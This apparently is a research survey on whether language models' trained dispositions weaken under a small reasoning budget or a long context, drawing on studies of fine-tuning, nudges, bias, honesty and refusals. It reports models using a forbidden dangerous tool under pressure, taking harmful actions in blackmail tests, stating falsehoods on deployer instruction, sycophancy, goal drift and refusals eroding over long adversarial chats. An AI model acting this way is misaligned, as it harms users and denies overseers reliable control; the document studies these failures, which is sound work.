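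When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios similar to the test, its rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. In a separate experiment, improvements from training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

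It is less clear that the reasons caused the improvement. To make the advice conversations, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, but rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

Anthropic nevertheless explains its reasoning in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, because it wants the model to understand and ideally agree with that reasoning. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training that teaches models to reason about whatever principles they are given. On principles absent from training, judges preferred the trained models' replies in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with models that only received a system prompt. But a disposition that works through written reasoning may need room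 for it, so this training could generalise well and still be vulnerable to a small reasoning budget.

OpenAI has also found wide generalisation. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which traits such as honesty and caution were rewarded. On 44 of 53 other evaluations, the model beat one trained with the same amount of computation. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gains, so the reward mattered more than the topics of the conversations.

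The new behaviour was also harder to reverse. When a prompt told the models to play a harmful medical adviser, average scores on health evaluations fell by 0.119 for the model trained on these traits and by 0.251 for the comparison model. This prompt did not test the models under load, because it gave them a new instruction. After training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general test of misaligned behaviour fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced the smaller drop.

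Pre-training still affects a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the text about AI in their pre-training data. They then compared models given the same fine-tuning and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A model with ordinary pre-training data chose the harmful option in 34 percent of test scenarios, compared with 9 percent for a model whose data included many extra accounts of well-behaved AI.

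Yet a model first trained on extra accounts of badly behaved AI started out worse than the ordinary model but did better after fine-tuning. Earlier tendencies therefore do not always persist in the expected direction. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Their fine-tuning data mostly concerned other kinds of harm, so more targeted training might have narrowed the gap.

### What changes inside the model

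The number of weights changed by fine-tuning does not show whether an old tendency is gone. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left more than 70 percent of weights unchanged, while training on examples changed most of them. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread across nearly the whole network, so this was not a thin layer added at the end. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) found that a few kilobytes can be enough to adapt a pre-trained model to tasks such as translation. This is strong evidence that most of the ability comes from pre-training, but a short instruction can still change behaviour a lot.

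A better test compares what a model represents internally with the answer it gives. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with true and false statements about which country a city is in, including negated ones such as "Lyon is not in Spain". The negated statements resemble conflict items, because this example is true even though Lyon and Spain do not belong together.

Laubrock used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to predict whether a statement is true. The score d′ measures how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, 4.54 was the maximum in this test, and a negative score means the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones.

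| Model | Probe, before and after fine-tuning | Answers before | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

The pre-trained models already contained the information, but their answers reflected little of it or reversed it. Fine-tuning on example replies largely or wholly corrected this.

Fine-tuning also changed more than the models' answers. Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. Before fine-tuning, the probe scored false negated statements above true ones in both models (−1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus), apparently because it tracked whether the city and country belonged together. After fine-tuning, it scored the true ones higher (0.69 and 3.05). This looks more like a changed first response than a correction added to the old one,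 especially in Apertus.

Laubrock also copied internal states from the fine-tuned version of each model into the pre-trained version to see which ones carried the improvement. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the statement itself, at the 12th of 32 layers, transferred 82 percent of the improvement. In Apertus, copying those states never transferred more than 23 percent, and most of the improvement came from the states for the text after the statement. So the same kind of training can change how one model represents a statement, but mainly change how another uses it.

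Fine-tuning can also introduce the unwanted tendency. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a cue in the prompt leads models to abandon an answer they know. In one family of models, the rate rose from 5.3 percent before fine-tuning to 57.7 percent after training on example replies. A researcher who assumes that every unwanted tendency comes from pre-training would choose the wrong conflict items for such a model.

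Fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply replace or cover a current model's earlier tendencies. After narrow training on demonstrations, a model can often revert to earlier behaviour in situations the training didn't cover, while broader training can change behaviour even in situations it never included. In at least one case, the model's internal response also changed. How well this holds under load depends on how load affects a model, which differs in important ways from how it affects a person.

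### Where the comparison with people holds

A model sends every token through the same series of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. To carry out a longer chain of steps, it has to write intermediate text. A small reasoning budget therefore works in the same way as a deadline, by limiting how many steps can follow one another. We expect both to do more harm to answers that must be worked out than to answers that are available immediately.

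But a model may not need extra capacity to suppress an old tendency. A person who holds back the word "fireman" uses working memory, which a second task can take up. If a model's weights suppress the tendency, they do so as part of the computation that every token receives anyway. A new disposition could therefore hold up well under load even if it only covers an older one.

Load could still undermine a trained disposition in other ways. A disposition that depends on written reasoning may fail when the model has no room to write, and one that depends on an instruction may fail when the model attends to other text instead. Unusual or messy input may also differ so much from the training examples that the model falls back on tendencies from pre-training, as Claude 4 apparently did in the blackmail tests.

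Attention is the part of a model most like a limited mental resource. At each step, a standard model scores the available tokens and divides a fixed total of attention among them in proportion to eˢ, where s is a token's score. If an instruction has a value of eˢ = 50 and 100 other tokens have a value of 1 each, the instruction gets a third of the attention. With 1,000 such tokens, it gets less than 5 percent. Real models make many such divisions in parallel and can learn to score an instruction much higher, so a long context need not weaken the instruction's influence in practice.

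A person holding a dot pattern in working memory can forget it, but a model can usually still draw on every token in its context. Findings from human memory tasks therefore apply only partly to models.

| Finding in people | Nearest condition for a model | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines harm answers that people have to work out | Small reasoning budget | Shared mechanism: fewer successive steps |
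| A memory task interferes with deliberation | Second task or long context | Partly shared: attention is divided, but the text remains |
| Training on one kind of puzzle does not help with others | Narrow training examples | Partly shared: the examples do not show which rule to learn |
| Worry makes skilled people choke | A prompt that stresses high stakes | Resemblance only |
| Lack of sleep causes lapses of attention | None | Weights do not tire |

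When a model does worse late in a long session, the cause has to lie in its context or in the software around it, not in fatigue. Starting a new context removes the earlier text, unless the software carries notes over. Researchers can therefore give a model the same item with and without load in separate contexts, and neither attempt affects the other. This is harder with people, who may stick to an answer they have just given.

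Similar behaviour in models and people is also a poor guide to whether the analogy between them holds. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pre-trained models matched people's behaviour better than fine-tuned versions of the same models did in almost every direct comparison, so fine-tuned models may make different mistakes from people on the same puzzle.

People give too little weight to the group sizes in the Person K problem, but fine-tuned models may give them too much. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent. That multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or about 2.77. Pre-trained models moved by only 6 to 51 percent of that amount, while five of the six fine-tuned models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that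 amount. Part of the reason is that fine-tuned models gave more extreme odds in general, but researchers still need to check whether a model underuses or overuses base rates before they use the puzzle as a conflict item.

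## What happens when a model has less room to reason?

A small reasoning budget limits a language model much as a deadline limits a person. Current models usually do worse on hard problems when they reason less, but the effect on their dispositions is harder to predict. Less reasoning makes some models more biased or less honest, though it seems to have little effect on how often they refuse requests.

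### How developers limit reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in a part of the output that users do not see. Developers can switch this step off or cap the number of tokens it may use. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short by inserting words such as "so the answer is" partway through.

Providers often offer only named effort levels, such as low, medium and high, and different names can select the same setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of models on company data tasks, lists several models with this problem. On GLM 5.3 Flash, low and medium both select high, so a comparison of low and high effort would test the same setting twice.

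A model with reasoning switched off can still work through a problem in its visible answer, so researchers also need to ask for a short answer and check that the model gave one.

A tight budget can cause a large general decline. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analysed data from particle physics experiments. At low effort it used about a fifth of its usual tokens, and in all three sessions it scored at most 11 percent of what an expert's analysis achieved. Medium, high and maximum effort gave similar results, although three sessions at each level were too few to reveal a small difference. On the company data tasks, GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort.

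More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models 200 questions about images of physics apparatus. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Sol's accuracy from 59.5 to 74.0 percent but lowered Gemini's from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. A model that reasons for longer may draw on more details of an image, and misreading those details can lead it to a wrong answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how a reasoning budget affects each model's general performance before they attribute a decline to a disposition.

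### Intuitive errors and belief bias in earlier models

The first researchers to give models psychologists' trick questions found many intuitive errors. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. They later extended the study to newer models. The table shows how often people and models gave the right answer and how often they gave the intuitive wrong one.

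| Who answered | Right | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The newer models usually wrote out their working without being told to. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, it began making the tempting errors but did not make other mistakes more often. We would expect this pattern if the model had been using its written working to correct an intuitive answer. But the study had no control items, and GPT-4 still solved most of the puzzles without any working.

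Telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut intuitive but wrong answers by 51 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 23, because other mistakes rose from 15 to 43 percent. Reasoning often stopped the model from giving the intuitive answer without enabling it to find the correct one.

GPT-3 could also learn to answer correctly without writing out its reasoning. With 30 solved examples in its prompt, its accuracy on bat-and-ball puzzles rose from 0 to about 78 percent. On puzzles about machines making widgets, two examples raised its accuracy from 2 to 92 percent, but a model can solve those by repeating the length of time given in the question. A correct first answer may therefore come from a shortcut, as it may in people who learn to choose the bigger group.

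Beliefs also led models into logical errors. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked models and people whether arguments were logically valid. All the models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with belief. Like people, they mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

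The study also used arguments made of nonsense words, which make good controls because nobody has beliefs about them. Models leaned only slightly towards calling these valid. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then...", beliefs made little difference to accuracy. Belief may therefore interfere mainly when the logic is hard, which is also when a model is most likely to need written steps.

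Newer models can still make belief-driven errors, despite GPT-4's success on the puzzles. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. The models showed a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. This result doesn't come from a comparison of models with and without reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether a smaller reasoning budget would make the bias worse.

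### Does reasoning protect a model from nudges?

A nudge makes people more likely to choose a particular option by changing how a website or form presents the choices. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested two nudges on models that operate a web browser. They ran 3,600 shopping trips with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high. On each trip, the model bought six groceries, choosing each from two products.

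One nudge preselected a product, and the other labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so models that weren't influenced should have picked that product half the time. The models did so in a control group with no nudge, with or without reasoning.

| Nudge | Chose the favoured product, reasoning off | Reasoning high |
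|---|---|---|
| Product selected in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues explain the opposite effects with the dual-process account. In their explanation, thinking weakens the effect of a preselected product, which works without any thought, and strengthens the effect of a label, which works only if the shopper considers it.

The models behind these averages differed widely. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84 to 48 percent, about the rate expected by chance. It increased how often GPT-5.4-mini chose the labelled product from 91 to 99 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time at both reasoning settings, so high reasoning could not have increased the effect.

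Following either nudge was less clearly a mistake. The user asked the model to pick its preferred products, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one. Keeping a preselected product does no harm if the two are equally good. These choices have no right answer that training taught the model to give, so they are not conflict items. In a better test, the user would ask for the cheapest milk and an expensive one would be preselected.

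### Bias, honesty and refusal

Developers train models to avoid stereotypes, and in some models the effect of this training seems to depend on reasoning. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to assign one of two names or groups to each word in a list. A model that assigned "Ben" to every career word and "Julia" to every family word would score 1, and one that divided each kind of word evenly between the two names would score 0. Each score below is an average over 15 stereotypes.

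| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Only Claude's score changed significantly. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, also scored much lower than GPT-4.1, which does not, but the two models may differ in other ways. The researchers had to prompt Llama to reason because it has no reasoning setting.

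Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups. For example, the word "cause" is neutral but often appears near unpleasant words such as "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations as it had reduced the stereotypes. Among the stereotypes, reasoning had the largest effect on the one linking race with guilt, which is widely known to be harmful, and the smallest on the one about skin tone, where words such as "dark" have many other meanings.

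This resembles a selective decline. Without reasoning, Claude showed the stereotypes its developers train it to avoid, while its other associations stayed much the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a better control than neutral words would be a task of similar difficulty with a right answer. Reasoning can also increase bias, as it did on more direct questions in earlier studies that Apsel and Jones cite.

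Reasoning also makes models more honest, at least in the advice they give. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a pay rise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer at once. They became more honest after reasoning, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but by about the same amount at low, medium and high levels.

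People seem to do the opposite. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest, so a prediction based on findings about people would have been wrong here.

The text a model writes while reasoning does not fully support the idea that reasoning helps it find arguments for honesty. Yuan and colleagues had another model read this text, with any stated decision removed, and predict the final choice. Its predictions were right about 97 percent of the time for honest choices but only about 53 percent for deceptive ones, which is close to guessing. Yuan and colleagues propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance tends to replace them with honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer and adding noise to the model's internal states all changed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

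Part of that difference arises because honest answers are more common. If every answer had an independent 80 percent chance of being honest, drawing new answers would turn 80 percent of the dishonest ones honest and 20 percent of the honest ones dishonest. The models' answers are not independent, but researchers would still have to allow for this effect before concluding that dishonest answers are especially fragile.

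Reasoning seems to matter less for refusals, although the evidence is thin. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), reasoning changed the refusal rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, by at most 1.5 points. Models can also tell some requests apart without a separate reasoning step. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with reasoning switched off. On average, they refused 23.6 percent of requests for help taking power from someone else and 3.1 percent of requests for help gaining power at nobody's expense. Every model refused the first kind more often.

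With a small reasoning budget, a model might refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, leaving its overall refusal rate unchanged. To judge whether the small budget weakens its disposition to refuse, researchers need requests that the model clearly should refuse, matched with harmless ones that look similar. If refusals of both rise, the model has become more cautious in general but no better at recognising harm.

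### Why a stated deadline is not load

A deadline in the prompt, such as ten minutes to finish a report, gives a model an incentive to cut corners but doesn't reduce its room to reason, because the model can still write as many tokens as before. A cap on tokens does reduce that room, so it counts as load even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

The main evidence on stated deadlines comes from *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which gave 12 models simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each model could try to finish its task with a safe tool or a dangerous one that its instructions forbade. The safe tool always failed. The model then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example by moving the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour. Other runs used messages about money, scarce resources, weak oversight,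 gaining power or threats to the model itself.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end. The final rate ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When researchers asked them directly, the models almost always said they were not allowed to use the tool, so they had not simply misunderstood the rule.

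Messages about time led to a rate of 46.4 percent, compared with 42.8 to 49.0 percent for the other kinds. Deadlines therefore worked about as well as money or power, as we would expect if all the messages acted as incentives.

The design also makes the effect of pressure hard to measure. The first figure covers one round, while the final one counts any use of the forbidden tool over up to 13 rounds, during which the safe tool kept failing. GPT-4o went from 4.7 to 46.1 percent. A constant 4.7 percent chance of using the tool in each round, with no effect of pressure, would have produced a total of 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 47 percent.

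But repetition can't explain all the failures. GPT-4o's were spread unevenly over the rounds, with 22 percent coming in the round after the first message and only 8.5 percent before it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate rose from 3.7 to 77.8 percent, while a constant chance of failure in each round would have produced about 39 percent. The messages probably mattered, but only a comparison group that received neutral reminders could show how much.

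Some models also relied on how the tool's name sounded. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8 percent of scenarios when the name sounded harmful and in 59.3 percent when it sounded harmless, although the warnings about the tool's consequences were the same.

Newer models can also give way to incentives and instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies when its deployer instructs it, through the system prompt, to state a falsehood that it judges fairly harmless. This is a serious weakness in the model's disposition to be honest, but it does not show what would happen if the model had less room to reason.

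### A two-response procedure for models

Researchers can adapt the psychologists' two-response procedure to a model:

1. Give the model an item and force an immediate answer, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token.
2. Give it the same item in a new context, let it reason, and record its answer.
3. Repeat both steps several times, with conflict items and control items.

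On a conflict item, each pair of answers fits one of four patterns.

| Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The trained answer comes first |
| Wrong | Right | Reasoning overrides the earlier tendency |
| Right | Wrong | Reasoning leads the model away from the trained answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model did not learn the answer, or reasoning fails to bring it out |

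A disposition should survive a small reasoning budget if the model usually answers correctly both before and after reasoning, but probably will not if the model often needs reasoning to correct a wrong first answer. Average accuracy can hide this difference, because a model that corrects some answers and spoils as many others scores the same before and after reasoning.

Even so, averages can sometimes show the minimum share of puzzles a model solved under both conditions. In Hagendorff's study, GPT-4 solved 96 percent of the puzzles when it could write out its working and 88 percent when it could not. It must have solved at least 84 percent both ways, since 88 + 96 − 100 = 84. That is at least 87 percent of the puzzles it solved with working.

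Yuan and colleagues used a similar procedure in their study of honesty. They counted how often reasoning changed a dishonest answer to an honest one and how often it did the reverse. They also made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning, which shows how much it has to write before it settles on an answer. This would be very hard to do with a person, because each interruption could change what they thought next.

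A model's answer can change from wrong to right by chance, which looks like a correction. If a model has an 80 percent chance of being right each time, two independent immediate answers will go from wrong to right on 16 percent of items and from right to wrong on another 16 percent. Researchers should therefore also collect a second immediate answer, and subtract the rate of change between the two immediate answers from the rate of change after reasoning.

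Yuan and colleagues found that asking a model to deliberate could make its answer more honest even before it had written any reasoning. Both conditions should therefore use the same prompt wording and differ only in how much the model can write.

Forcing an immediate answer may also put a model in a situation it rarely met in training, especially if its developers trained it to reason before every answer. It could then perform poorly because the situation is unfamiliar, not because of any earlier tendency. If so, its immediate answers should be worse on control items too.

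## Do trained dispositions weaken as the context grows?

Most tests of a model's dispositions use one short prompt, but people now talk to models for hours and have them work as agents on long tasks with software tools. In some long contexts, models refuse less, drop their usual manner or stop following instructions. In the few experiments that separate the possible causes, the content of the text, especially what the model has already said and done, often seems to matter more than its length.

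### Length, irrelevant material and history

Three things usually grow together in a long session: the number of tokens, the amount of material irrelevant to the current request, and the history of what the user and the model have said and done. The first two are forms of load. The history also takes up attention, but it gives the model a pattern to continue, as pre-training taught it to do. If the model has repeatedly given in to a user, that pattern conflicts with its trained disposition to hold firm, a conflict that irrelevant text alone would not create.

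Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated some of these effects in a simple bookkeeping task. Qwen3-8B, a small model, received 400 records one at a time with its reasoning switched off. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. It never lost count in 20 runs without extra text, but it lost count in all 20 runs with a block of irrelevant text before each record. Its copying and adding showed no reliable change.

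Length can't easily explain this. At the 100th record, the block made the prompt only about 14 percent longer. Without the block, the model kept count to the end, when its context was much longer. The block's irrelevance may not explain it either, because a list of codes useful for another part of the task disrupted the count at least as much.

To test the effect of history, Serval altered one of the model's past answers by adding 10 to its count. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an accurate reminder of the count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. Serval also cites earlier findings that a longer context lowers accuracy even when the extra text is blank space. Other findings it cites show that a model's past errors make new ones more likely unless it can reason before answering.

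### How a long context could weaken a disposition

In the earlier example, an instruction with a value of 50 got a third of the model's attention when 100 other tokens had a value of 1 each. With 100,000 such tokens, the instruction would need a value of 50,000 to keep that share. Since the value is eˢ, its score s would have to rise from about 3.9 to 10.8. That is a modest rise for a thousandfold increase in length, but a model may learn to make it only if its training includes contexts that long.

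Distracting text can do similar harm without making the context longer. If ten of the original 100 tokens also had a value of 50, perhaps because they resembled the instruction, the instruction's share would fall from a third to about 8 percent.

A disposition that fine-tuning has built into the weights can't lose attention in this way, because it is not text in the context. But the model still has to detect what calls for the disposition, which may be a few words among thousands. Earlier replies could also interfere. Qi and colleagues found that safety training in older models mostly affected the first few words of a reply, and a long run of replies that open by complying may push the next one to open the same way.

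When a context fills up, the software around an agent often replaces older text with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that this can delete a safety constraint, since the constraint may not come up again until the agent breaks it. This problem is different from load because the model no longer has the information it needs.

### Refusals in padded contexts

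Padding a prompt with meaningless text comes closest to testing the effect of length alone. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful and harmless tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of random padding in their main comparison. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 percent with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length.

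These changes are hard to interpret because both of the less stable models also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. But Grok's refusal rate began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, while its performance on harmless tasks collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000. Some of the drop in its refusals may therefore have been separate from its general decline.

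For GPT-4.1-nano, padding with random text lowered scores on harmful tasks more than padding with fiction or encyclopedia articles, and padding with descriptions of other tasks lowered them most. This fits the idea that text resembling the instruction competes with it. Padding also lowered scores more when it came after the task description than before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models have trouble connecting an instruction with an action across a long gap because such gaps are rare in training, but they did not test this.

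Refusal rates moved in opposite directions across the models in this experiment, which matters more than the exact rates because these models are well behind current ones. Context length has no uniform effect on refusal, and an average over several models could hide large changes in each.

### Long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" here can only mean that the model applies its training less reliably in long conversations.

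OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025 it built a set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in longer conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a further update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how many failures remain.

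The 2026 tests also measured whether the model can use earlier messages to recognize when an otherwise ordinary question is worrying. This is a different skill from the one in the hotline example, where the model has to keep the history from weakening its answer. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now carries short safety notes from one conversation to another, because a new chat would otherwise lose the warning signs.

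Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how safely three openly available models respond when a user keeps asking for the same thing. One request was for specialised medical advice and the other was about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a separate classifier judged each reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier judged safe.

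| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test with only the first message would have missed nearly all of these failures. But the decline does not show that length weakened the models' disposition to refuse. It could also fall if a model always had a 15 percent chance of giving an unsafe reply after a safe one, and a 5 percent chance of giving a safe reply after an unsafe one. A model whose first reply is safe would then give safe replies about 50 percent of the time by the sixth reply and 25 percent by the 51st, even though each chance depends only on the previous reply and never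 changes. This example can't explain the whole decline, because its rate of safe replies would level off after about 20 replies, and Salmani and Lewis saw a further fall near the end.

Salmani and Lewis also think the conversation history caused the decline. As the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the model's replies did not recover. They caution that a classifier can rate a message as safe even when it still pursues the harmful aim. They also did not test the model with the harmful request after 50 replies of harmless conversation, which would have shown how much of the decline came from length.

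### Persona drift in coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did include such a comparison in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with coding agents, and asked the model an unrelated question at several points in a session. They put the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and with the same number of turns. In the sessions, they asked each question in a copy of the context, which they then discarded so that the question could not affect later turns. A model that normally denies having preferences might now, for example, name Python as its favourite programming language.

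Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner. On the one session that Ding and colleagues tried with 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the gap. The gap was often there at the first point measured and generally didn't grow with the session. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so ordinary coding work seems to change a model's manner quickly, whatever the particular history.

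After one short exchange restating how the assistant should behave, nearly all the models tested returned to their usual manner. Results from placebo exchanges suggest that part of the effect came from the interruption itself. The contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, and a stated liking for Python is harmless, so the result is weak evidence about more serious dispositions in much longer sessions.

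A role set only by a prompt can also fade. In *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B played students with assigned learning profiles. Real students showed their profiles more clearly as a session went on, but the model's match to its assigned profile stayed flat or fell towards chance. The model kept to its role better when the software planned several steps at a time from the profile, instead of having the model reapply it at every action.

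### Goals and instructions in agent runs

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agents had to maximise profit while receiving messages and news that urged them to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

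Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, although neither had drifted over 30 steps of its own. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini's record of bad decisions did more harm than the number of steps. Models with reasoning switched on resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

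In a related experiment, several models spent new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also drifted with a vaguer prompt, but stopped drifting when it was told explicitly to use the whole budget, including existing shares, for the goal. Some apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable interpretation of unclear instructions.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal. This looks like override, with reasoning helping the model break a pattern set by its own earlier actions.

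*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that go against values models learn in training. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 coding requests in random order. The system prompt favoured one value over another, for example by telling the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the opposite, ranging from friendly tips to notices about an outside audit.

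Pressure from these comments substantially raised violations wherever any occurred. Violations also tended to rise with more steps, but much less consistently. In the clearest case, GPT-5 mini had a system prompt instruction to skip repeated security checks for speed, and the comments contained arguments for the checks. It broke this instruction in no runs at the start and in every run by the ninth request. The other two models rarely broke it.

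GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy, as their trained dispositions gained influence relative to the instruction in the prompt. Counting every broken instruction as a failure of training would therefore mistake a stronger disposition for a weaker one in these two models. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy under pressure.

The comments are not load as defined here, because a notice that auditors have found a serious privacy breach is a reason to reconsider what the developer wants. The agents also met more comments as they took more steps, so we can't fully separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the additional steps in these runs. Without any comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 still broke the convenience rule more often as the runs went on. A second check found no sign that they had planned to break it, so they may have lost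 track of it.

Newer models can lose track of instructions too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training on this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, but the result suggests that at least part of the weakness comes from training rather than a fixed limit on attention.

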